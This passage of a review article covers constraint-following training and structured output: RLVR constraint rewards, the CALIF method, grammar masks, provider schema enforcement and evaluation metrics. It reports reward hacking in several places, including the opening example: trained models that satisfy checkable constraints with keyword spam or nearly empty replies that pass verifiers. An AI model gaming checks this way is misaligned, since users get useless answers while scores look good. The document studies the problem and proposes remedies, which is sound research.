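One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer had to include at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted sections. An over-trained model replied by repeating the keywords "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold over and over.

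The next table shows the effect on Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with SFT and DPO. IFEval and IFBench measure how often a model meets checkable constraints. Training covered the constraint types in IFEval but none of the 58 in IFBench. In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge rates replies to general requests.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
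| Constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The rise on IFBench shows that the model learned something general about meeting constraints. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, which means the training also damaged its replies to requests without added constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other abilities as slight, which fits the results in mathematics and general knowledge, where scores fell by only one to two points, but not the drop on AlpacaEval.

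GPT-4.1 then rated replies to the constrained prompts only on how well they answered the request, ignoring the constraint. It gave higher ratings to the replies the model had written before RLVR. The researchers' explanation is that the reward teaches a model to prioritize the constraint.

#### Adding a preference reward

To soften this priority, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, trained on preferences, to score a reply's general quality. If the constraint reward V is above zero, the total reward is V + 1 when the preference score is above 7, roughly the average, and V − 0.5 otherwise. A reply that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however good it is.

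The mixed reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. Longer training might improve the balance, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical run lasts about 2,000.

#### DPO with the same checks

The same programs can also build preference pairs for DPO, in which the preferred reply meets every constraint and the rejected reply breaks at least one. DPO raised the SFT version of Tülu 3 from 72.8 to 76.9 on IFEval and from 20.7 to 25.2 on IFBench. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts reached 85.8 on IFEval and 28.6 on IFBench.

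Preference pairs were hard to find for difficult prompts. The five models that supplied the replies met all the constraints only 6% to 26% of the time, and most succeeded on the same easy prompts. DPO still improved both scores, which is evidence against Mahesh's conclusion from the trait-word experiment that preference pairs cannot teach a model to meet several requirements at once.

### The same pattern in released models

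Yoon and colleagues tested whether meeting constraints also makes leading models' answers worse. They gave the models requests from IFBench with and without the added constraints. Programs checked whether each reply met the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request.

Every model answered well without a constraint, and adding one made its answers worse. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, and the most compliant models lost the most quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one prompt with a substantial explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the constraint check and scored 2.00.

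The comparison between models cannot show that training caused the pattern, because the models differ in many other ways. The Olmo 3 family allows a closer comparison, since its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. But the RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so constraint training may not explain the whole decline.

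Yoon and colleagues trained models on the data that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. They used Tülu 3 8B and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, running each Qwen3 model with and without hidden reasoning. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five set-ups. It fell most for constraints on individual words, which the models had found hardest before training, and the replies to those prompts became much shorter.

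### CALIF: rewarding a range of likelihoods

An empty reply such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is very improbable as an answer to the request alone. The probability of a reply given only the request is the factor in Bayes' rule that the constraint reward leaves out. Yoon and colleagues put it back in a limited form with CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request without them.
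2. The original model then scores both replies by their average log-probability per token, given the request alone. The score of the constrained reply becomes the lower limit and the score of the unconstrained reply the upper limit.
3. During training, the original model scores every new reply in the same way.
4. A reply below the lower limit earns only its constraint reward. A reply between the limits earns an extra 0.1, provided that it meets at least one constraint. A reply above the upper limit earns nothing.

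Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.6, and three replies all meet the constraint. A bare list of numbers scores −5 and gets a reward of 1, a proper explanation scores −1 and gets 1.1, and a phrase repeated many times scores −0.3 and gets 0. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so the 0.1 bonus can favour the explanation over the list even when both meet the constraint. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, CALIF gives no bonus but still withholds the reward above the upper limit.

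Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol chose CALIF's replies over those of models trained with the plain constraint reward about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 scores from three other benchmarks, which cover content and style as well as checkable constraints, while the plain reward beat them on 14. But CALIF achieved less than half of the plain reward's gain in constraint satisfaction.

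The experiments with Qwen3 1.7B show what each part of the method contributes:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraint and direct likelihood rewards | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
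| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

#### Why rewarding likelihood directly fails

The simplest correction is to add a bonus that grows with the reply's probability. Yoon and colleagues tried this, and quality fell even further than with the constraint reward alone. The model learned to write long, repetitive replies, because each repetition is easy to predict and raises the reply's average probability. Macocco and colleagues found that perplexity has the same weakness as a measure of fluency.

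Part of the problem is that the reward uses the average log-probability per token, while Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole reply, which falls with every added token. Multiplying the averages in the table by the reply lengths gives a total log-probability of about −730 for the original model's replies and −1,140 for the repetitive ones. By this rough measure, the repetitive replies are much less probable. However, rewarding the total would tend to favour short replies.

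CALIF avoids the problem because a reply between the limits gets no extra reward for being more predictable, and a reply above the upper limit gets no reward at all.

#### Why a stronger KL penalty is not enough

Yoon and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty when training Qwen3 1.7B with the plain constraint reward. At 50 times the normal strength, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

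A KL penalty discourages every change from the original model, including replacing a good answer that breaks the constraint with a good answer that meets it. The penalty is measured against the original's replies to the full prompt, including the constraint, so if the original often meets a hard constraint with an almost empty reply, the penalty does little to discourage such replies. In the earlier three-response example, a stronger penalty raised quality only by bringing back the good answer that broke the constraint. CALIF scores each reply against the request without the constraint, which distinguishes the almost empty reply from the full one. It also preserved most of the quality without a KL penalty.

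#### Using a judge instead

A language model can also judge quality during training. Yoon and colleagues gave the same 0.1 bonus to replies that both met a constraint and received an above-average score from a judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 under CALIF, but met fewer of the constraints (26.9% compared with 29.8%). Qwen3 4B with hidden reasoning showed the same trade-off.

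The judge has an advantage on quality because it uses almost the same instructions as the judge in the final evaluation. But it has to write a verdict on every reply, whereas CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model already in memory.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Some constraints conflict with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. No method could make that summary as good as an ordinary one. The researchers tried to keep prompts with an outright conflict out of IFBench.

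The clearest evidence of avoidable loss comes from prompts on which the model already met the constraint before training. On these prompts, training with the constraint reward lowered average quality by 1.26 points, while CALIF left it unchanged. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After training with the constraint reward, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

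Quality fell by 2.05 points with the constraint reward and by 0.28 with CALIF in cases where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed. For example, a user asked for definitions of four musical terms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model wrote the definitions but left out the markers. The model trained with the constraint reward listed the four terms without definitions. The model trained with CALIF included both markers and definitions, and its response scored a point higher than the original model's.

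These figures suggest that most of the loss comes from the reward rather than the constraints, but they don't give an exact share. CALIF fixed fewer failures, and probably the easier ones, so the loss of 0.28 may not apply to everything the plain reward fixed. On the other hand, the judge rated replies against the request without the constraint, so it may have taken off points for odd features the user had asked for. A more direct test would compare each reply with the best compliant answer an expert could write.

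#### Choosing constraints that suit the answer

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint training need not reduce general quality. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged soft constraints such as style and content. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. This training raised the SFT version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gained almost 16 points on IFEval and lost about one on AlpacaEval.

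The starting point may explain part of the difference from the results of Pyatkin and colleagues, since an AlpacaEval score of 7.9 leaves much more room to improve than one of 33.5. The constraints also differed. Peng and colleagues had a language model write constraints by describing features of existing answers, so at least one reasonable reply was compatible with each set. Pyatkin and colleagues added constraints from a fixed list, with no such link to an answer. The verifier also has to read the content to judge soft constraints, which makes an empty reply less likely to pass.

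When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only the program's checks, the score on IFEval fell to 74.7%. On CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints, it fell to 59%, below the 63% from before training. This may reflect coverage more than quality, because 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft and this version didn't score them. Peng and colleagues did not measure how well replies to constrained prompts answered the request, so their results don't rule out the loss that Yoon and colleagues found. The judge is also slow. Scoring took about 80% of each training step's time, even with eight graphics processors reserved for QwQ.

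### Training with the mask on

GrammarRL, Tuccio and colleagues' method for training a model under the mask, needs no example answers. For each input, the model samples three replies under the mask, and beam search produces a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each reply on the two measures described earlier: its probability and how well the model could reconstruct the input from it.

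The frozen model computes both scores without the mask, because masking rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens, which would hide poor choices. If the grammar allows only one token and the model assigned it a probability of 0.001, masking raises that probability to 1, while the unmasked score still uses 0.001.

Training then compares each reply's combined score with the average of the other three. If the scores are −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6, the last reply scores 0.4 above the average of the others, so the model becomes more likely to write it. Training also includes a KL penalty.

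The table breaks down the results by task and model size. Every result uses a mask, the scores run from 0 to 100, and the subject areas are those of research abstracts:

| Task and Llama model | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language notation, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Sign-language notation, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Subject areas, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
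| Subject areas, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Greedy decoding improved in every case after training, which shows that a model can learn to avoid some of the poor choices that a mask would force on it. The gain varied widely, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved by only one point on sorting abstracts. Importance sampling, which generates ten masked replies and reweights them, did better on that task, scoring 44.2 against the trained model's 40.0 on the same test sets. On names, beam search with the original 8-billion-parameter model still scored well above the trained model with greedy decoding.

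Results also depend on the balance between the two scores. With the 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the reconstruction of the input raised the result for subject areas to 62.2 but lowered the result for names to 59.7, far below that of the untrained model. An equal mix improved on greedy decoding in every case but was often not the best mix. To find a better one, a developer would need some labelled examples for testing, although the training itself needs none.

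GrammarRL and the JSON experiment by Ahn and colleagues suggest that the best way to combine training with a mask depends on the available data. If there are good examples, ordinary fine-tuning can teach both format and content, and adding a mask afterwards may help little or even do harm. Training under the mask can improve the content when only inputs and a grammar are available, while the mask guarantees the format. Tuccio and colleagues did not compare their method with supervised fine-tuning or with the same training without a mask, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using the mask during training. They also note that each change to the grammar requires new training, which makes the method better suited to a stable format with many requests than to software that sends a new schema every time.

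## Evidence from deployed systems and from users

Commercial providers also combine training with masking. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a feature that makes replies match a developer's JSON schema. OpenAI first trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and the model scored 93% on the company's own schema-following benchmark. OpenAI considered this too unreliable for developers, so it added a token mask, which raised the score to 100%.

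A failure rate of 7% is a serious problem for software that makes many calls. If failures were independent, a program that made ten calls would get ten valid replies only 48% of the time.

Both figures measure only adherence. OpenAI did not report whether the mask improved or worsened the content of the replies, although it warned that the values in a valid reply can still be wrong. For such mistakes, it recommended adding examples to the instructions or splitting the task into simpler parts. It also reported that an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40%, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to show how much the schema training helped.

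Apple's guided generation combines prompting, training and masking to let app developers request structured replies from a model with about 3 billion parameters on the user's device. In July 2025, Apple explained that its software adds the format to the prompt, the model has had extra training on a dataset of such formats, and a mask enforces the format in the output (Apple, 2025). Apple's 2026 developer documentation, *Generating Swift data structures with guided generation*, describes a setting for whether the schema goes into the prompt. Apple gives no figures for how much each method contributes.

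### Limits of the providers' guarantees

Even with a mask, a reply may not match the schema. OpenAI noted in 2024 that the model can refuse an unsafe request, that a reply can reach its maximum length before it is complete, and that OpenAI's guarantee of a match does not cover parallel function calls.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, undated documentation that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, lists the same exceptions for refusals and length. It also notes that when a field accepts only certain labels, the model may return one with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". The service reports no error, so a program that compares labels exactly could reject the reply or file it wrongly.

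Providers also support different parts of the JSON Schema language. OpenAI's 2024 system accepted recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of the same kind, as a section of a web page can contain other sections. Anthropic does not accept recursive schemas or limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. It also allows at most 24 optional fields per request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar.

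Anthropic returns an error when a schema contains an unsupported feature, so the developer knows about the problem. Google instead processes the request and ignores the unsupported part, according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, undated documentation with examples for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its list of supported features does not include "pattern", which can require text to match a format such as a postcode, so Gemini could put any text in a field meant for a postcode. Google's promise that replies always follow the schema holds only for the features on the list.

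#### Field order and room for reasoning

Field order, which caused some of the worst scores in the format experiments, also depends on the provider. Anthropic keeps the developer's order but moves required fields ahead of optional ones. If a schema has an optional "reasoning" field followed by a required "answer" field, the model writes the answer first. Making both fields required prevents this.

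The alphabetical sorting that lowered Gemini's scores occurred with all 100 randomly generated schemas in a test by dylancastillo.co. Google now states that its Python software keeps the developer's field order by default. Requests made without that software still return fields in alphabetical order, with required fields first, unless the developer specifies an order.

Advice on where to put the reasoning has changed too. In 2024, OpenAI suggested a separate reasoning field to improve the final answer. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Its models can reason before the reply in a separate thinking stage, where the mask does not apply. This arrangement resembles the one that did best in most of the controlled experiments.

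### Google's warnings about quality

Google warns that enforcing a schema can make answers worse, for example when the prompt lacks the information for a required field. The model then fills in the field mainly from what it learned in training. In a weather forecast, it might invent a wind speed for a day when the source text gives none. Google recommends allowing such fields to be null, which reduces made-up answers. The mask only permits output that fits the schema, so the developer has to make sure the schema allows for missing information.

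Google also advises against repeating the schema in the prompt, since this can lower quality, and adds that errors can result if the repeated schema lists the fields in a different order from the original. Gemini already receives the schema as part of its input, including the field names and descriptions, so this advice is consistent with the experiments in which small models needed a description of the format. Anthropic likewise adds an explanation of the format to the prompt automatically.

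The third warning comes from Google Cloud's undated guide to tuning Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Google lists as a known issue that schema enforcement can lower the quality of a tuned model's answers. Google says this happens because enforcement is off during tuning, so the model does not learn to work with it. It advises leaving enforcement off after tuning as well, because the tuned model has already learned the format.

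The missing mask can't be the whole explanation, because a correct mask never makes a correct, valid reply less likely. Turning on enforcement also adds the schema to the model's input, and the tuning examples may not have included it. Enforcement may also impose a different field order from the one in those examples, in which case the mask would block replies the model had learned to write. Google gives no measurements, so these explanations are guesses.

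The advice is consistent with the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which a fine-tuned model followed its schema less often with a mask than without one. It is unclear whether the warning applies to newer Gemini models.

### How many schemas masking software supports

*JSONSchemaBench*, by Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), tested how well masking software handles about 10,000 schemas from real projects. The schemas include ones for function calls, server settings files and the Washington Post's article format. The researchers compared four open-source programs with the built-in systems of OpenAI and Gemini. All the versions date from around late 2024, so the scores don't describe current software.

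The researchers first used each system's documentation to count the schemas whose features it fully supported. They then generated one reply per schema and checked it with a separate program. The open-source programs all ran on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own models. In the table, "accepted" means that the system processed the schema without an error, and "valid" means that it also produced a reply that matched the schema. The hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

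| System | Schemas supported, out of 10,206 | Function calls: accepted, valid | Hard schemas: accepted, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without a mask | – | 100%, 90% | 100%, 13% |
| Guidance | 7,100 | 98%, 96% | 60%, 41% |
| llama.cpp | 6,727 | 98%, 95% | 61%, 39% |
| Outlines | 6,081 | 99%, 95% | 47%, 3% |
| XGrammar | 5,401 | 100%, 93% | 69%, 28% |
| OpenAI | 3,403 | 89%, 89% | 9%, 9% |
| Gemini | 3,401 | 86%, 86% | under 1% |

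Masking made little difference on function calls, because even a very small model got 90% of them right without it. On the hard schemas, Guidance and llama.cpp roughly tripled the share of valid replies, but most attempts still failed. Outlines did worse than no mask, mainly because it ran out of time. Each system had 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to generate the reply.

OpenAI and Gemini accepted far fewer schemas than the open-source programs did, but their replies almost always matched the schemas they accepted. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy of offering only the features that a provider can enforce reliably. A developer can simplify a rejected schema but may not notice that a reply violates an accepted one until another program fails.

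The programs also differed in speed. On medium-sized schemas, Guidance took 8 milliseconds per token and Outlines took 47, compared with 17 for the model without a mask.

#### Masks that are too loose or too strict

A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains example documents marked as valid or invalid. The researchers checked whether each mask was under-constrained, meaning that it let a model write an invalid document, or over-constrained, meaning that it blocked a valid one.

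XGrammar accepted more schemas than Guidance but enforced them less completely. It permitted invalid documents in 38 of the 43 test categories, compared with one for Guidance. Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

The problem persisted in October 2026. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents masking software for diffusion language models, reports 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted complete JSON texts that broke the original schema. One of these schemas uses "oneOf", which requires a value to match exactly one option from a list, in this case a whole number, a string, any number, true or false, and null. The value 5 is invalid because it is both a whole number and a number, but a grammar that only lists the options would accept it. The paper's own software more often refuses such schemas. It could not handle the meaning of 13.7%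 of the benchmark's schemas, which caused about three-quarters of its failures.

An over-constrained mask is the more serious problem for response quality, because it can block the correct answer. XGrammar had this fault in 5 categories, Guidance in 7, Outlines in 16 and llama.cpp in 18.

#### Effect on accuracy

Geng and colleagues also tested accuracy on the three reasoning tasks from the dispute between Tam and colleagues and Kurt. They used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, and the model wrote its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in another:

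| System | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

None of the masks lowered the score on any task, but the choice of program affected scores almost as much as whether a mask was used. The researchers suggest that Guidance did best because it repairs awkward token boundaries where the prompt ends and the reply begins. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so an independent test of Guidance's lead would be useful.

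The gains come from very simple schemas, so they don't show what happens to the contents of a reply with hundreds of fields. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by scoring both the individual values in JSON replies and whether the replies follow the schema.

### Live services with and without enforcement

Ferguson and colleagues measured the effect of schema enforcement on commercial services. In their main experiment on copying documents into JSON, they put the schema in the prompt. They then repeated all 210 extractions with each provider's enforcement feature, and the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77.

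Most of this fall came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid outputs when it was in the prompt. Without the résumés, 81 of 168 outputs were valid with the schema in the prompt and 77 of 168 with enforcement, almost no difference.

The effect on individual models was much larger. These are the shares of fields that each model filled in correctly for research papers, counting every field in an invalid output as wrong:

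| Model | Schema in prompt | Provider's enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 0% |

All four OpenAI and Google models did better with schema enforcement. The two OpenAI models had often returned nothing when the schema was in the prompt, so enforcement may have helped them mainly by getting them to reply. With enforcement, the Claude models produced no valid outputs for research papers, which Ferguson and colleagues link to Anthropic's limits on complex schemas. A developer could discover this failure with one test request and go back to putting the schema in the prompt.

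Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that enforcement can distract a model from the document. Their example is GPT-5, whose score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. But the test used only ten agreements, with 13 fields each, so two invalid outputs could cause a drop that large. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 improved on the same documents.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of masking. Turning on enforcement also moved the schema out of the prompt, and each provider may have added its own instructions in its place. Outsiders also don't know how much training each model has had on structured output. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, left out the providers' enforcement features because they vary by company and version in how strictly they apply a schema. A test with matched prompts would need the provider's cooperation or an open model.

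### What developers want and what they report

For *We Need Structured Output* (2024), Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues surveyed 51 potential users, all experienced industry professionals, who described 134 uses for constraints on model output. Some uses required a particular format or length, often because other software had to read the reply. Others required a certain style or content, such as a reply without made-up facts.

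The respondents tended to prefer a menu or setting for formats and lengths, partly because they expected it to be more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. They preferred to specify style and content in ordinary language. This fits the division between hard and soft constraints. The survey appeared a few months before OpenAI's announcement, and the respondents were professionals who already worked with language models. Their preferences may differ from those of developers who have since used schema enforcement, or of people who only use the finished products.

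Developers later reported failures that a guarantee of valid output does not prevent. In *FoundationModels guided generation*, a thread on Apple's developer forum that began in August 2026, one developer reports that long structured requests that had taken 4 to 12 seconds took 77 to 170 seconds or more on a test version of macOS 27. The developer said the same app had worked normally on the previous test version.

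Apple's staff traced the problem to guided generation and suggested adding "Respond in well formatted JSON" to the instructions, but the developer found that this made no measurable difference. Comparing two Apple models was more informative. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, completed all five requests in 5 to 14 seconds each. With AFM 3 Core Advanced, five of ten requests ran until the model had no room left for more text, and some of the retried sections contained fabricated evidence.

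This resembles the decoder that Dang and colleagues described, which keeps opening JSON braces until it reaches the length limit. Apple has not explained the cause in the thread, and a software fault that affects one model is weak evidence about masking in general. The fault does show that a provider's update can make structured output worse without any change to the app, so developers need to repeat their tests after each update.

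Another developer in the thread found that the model's output always matched the required structure but sometimes attached a correct fact to the wrong source. The developer solved this by having ordinary software track the sources and having the model write only the text.

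## How evaluations measure and weigh adherence and quality

The app that sometimes linked a fact to the wrong source would still score full marks on a test that checked only structure, because its output always had the required structure. The best-known benchmarks for following instructions are much like this test. A fuller evaluation also requires measuring how good the answer is and deciding how much a broken constraint should count against a good answer.

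### How IFEval and IFBench score a reply

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a word count, a ban on commas or a reply entirely in JSON. The researchers attached one to three constraints to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand.

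Each reply gets a strict check and a loose one. The strict check runs the program on the reply as written. The loose check runs it on eight versions of the reply, made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The reply passes if any version does. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from failing a reply that otherwise follows the rule, but it can also pass a reply that broke the rule. For example, if the limit is 100 words and the reply has 110, removing a 15-word first line brings it under the limit.

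The results also depend on what the benchmark counts. Suppose one prompt has three constraints and another has one, and a model meets two constraints in the first prompt and the only constraint in the second. Its accuracy per constraint is 75%, because it met three of the four constraints. Its accuracy per prompt is 50%, because a prompt counts only if the reply meets all its constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses the similar term "prompt-level accuracy" for the average share of constraints met in each prompt, which would be 83% here.

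GPT-4's four accuracies on IFEval in 2023 ranged from 76.9% (strict, per prompt) to 85.4% (loose, per constraint). *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4. An "IFEval score" that doesn't specify how it was calculated can therefore vary by eight points for the same replies.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because they thought models had overfitted to the constraints in IFEval, where some models with only 2 billion parameters already scored above 80%. IFBench combines 300 requests from real conversations with 58 new types of constraint, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. People checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark keeps IFEval's strict and loose checks. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, a model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every constraint.

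Neither benchmark's programs check whether the reply answers the request. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a short enough reply passes even if it gives the wrong name. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another IFEval test that a model can pass by writing any single letter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found several IFEval cases with requirements that may be impossible to meet, which would make those tests unfair to the model.

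These gaps matter because readers may take the score as a measure of general ability. Artificial Analysis includes IFBench in *All evaluations*, its list of the tests it uses to compare models. Yoon and colleagues found in an audit that leading models earned full credit for nearly empty answers, but they report that the firm and several model developers judge instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

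### Testing twelve systems on the same terms

For soft constraints such as a positive tone, research teams tend to choose their own classifiers and test data, which makes published results hard to compare. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) compares twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts. The systems controlled sentiment, topic or required words, and included fine-tuned models, decoding methods and two prompted chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The sentiment score was the average of three classifiers, and the topic score was the average of three others. For required words, Lorandi and Belz averaged four measures of how many appeared.

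Six of the systems had published results on one of the same datasets, which allowed eight comparisons. The figures are the share of texts with the wanted property:

| System and property | First published | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
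| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five results were lower than first published and three were higher. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, and with eight pairs it was not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do.

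DExperts had the largest drop, to 50.5% on sentiment. Sentiment was a choice between positive and negative, so this is about what it would score if its control had no effect. The original result may not hold up under other classifiers, or the control may not have been working in the rerun.

The choice of sentiment classifier could reverse the ranking of two methods. GeDi, a decoding method, scored 95.0% and 97.6% on two of the classifiers, while Prior CTG scored 92.8% on both. On the third, GeDi scored 81.0% and Prior CTG scored 92.3%. That classifier came from the original work on Prior CTG, and in a separate test it recognised only 73% of positive reviews.

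The definition of success could also change how well a system appeared to perform. BOLT included at least one of four required words in 99% of its texts but all four in only 27%. When the systems had to control sentiment and topic together, Multi CTG averaged 37.5% over the two properties and got both right in 12.5% of its texts. Both figures match random guessing, which would get the sentiment right 50% of the time with two options and the topic right 25% of the time with four.

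#### Perplexity and SLOR

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency with SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, and compared it with perplexity:

SLOR = (ln P(text) − ln Pᵤ(text)) / n

P(text) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and n is the text's length in tokens. Pᵤ(text) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context, so it is low for a text full of rare words. Subtracting its logarithm removes most of the penalty that perplexity imposes on rare words.

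For example, take two sentences of ten tokens. The first uses common words and has ln P = −30 and ln Pᵤ = −60. The second uses rarer words and has ln P = −50 and ln Pᵤ = −80. Their perplexities are about 20 and 148, but both have a SLOR of 3.

Perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently. In the sentiment test, Falcon with a plain instruction came 11th of 13 entries on perplexity and 5th on SLOR. (The 13 entries include several versions of each chat model.) Almost all the disagreement came from the chat models. Without them, the two sentiment rankings had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of measure matters most when a study compares prompted chat models with older systems.

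Like perplexity, SLOR can reward repetitive text, because its adjustment for how common each token is in general doesn't correct for repetition. In the topic test, CTRL, an older model trained to follow control codes, had the highest SLOR, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems.

### Combining adherence and quality

Suppose system A always meets the constraint, with answers of quality 4 out of 10. System B meets it 80% of the time, and its compliant answers have quality 8. Write C for the share of replies that comply and Q for the quality of the compliant ones, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The common ways of combining the two give these results:

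| Method | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | C and Q | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Quality counted only if the constraint is met | C × Q | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5C + 0.5Q | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 2CQ / (C + Q) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | √(CQ) | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Reporting adherence and quality separately lets readers apply their own priorities, but it doesn't establish which system is better overall when each is ahead on one score. It can also mislead if the quality score covers all replies. If half the replies comply and average quality is 5, every compliant reply might score 0 and every other reply 10. Evaluations therefore also need to report the quality of the compliant replies alone.

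#### Counting quality only when the constraint is met

This method gives every violation a score of zero, which suits software that discards invalid replies. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) uses a version of it for 1,000 Python programming tasks with an average of seven constraints each. An answer counts towards its C2A score only if the code is correct and meets every constraint.

The method is harsh when there are many constraints, because one small violation makes the whole response count as a failure. The strong models in that study met more than 90% of individual constraints but met all of a task's constraints only 39% to 66% of the time. If failures were independent, a model that met each of seven constraints 90% of the time would meet all seven only 48% of the time. The share of constraints met would be more informative for a developer who can easily fix one missing comment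 in the code.

#### Weighted sums

*LIFT* (2026) gives partial credit by using a weighted sum. It tests models on writing documents that follow a set outline and meet further constraints on particular sections. The outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else, including the required content of each section, counts for 90%. A well-formatted document with no real content therefore scores close to zero, which corrects the main weakness of IFEval.

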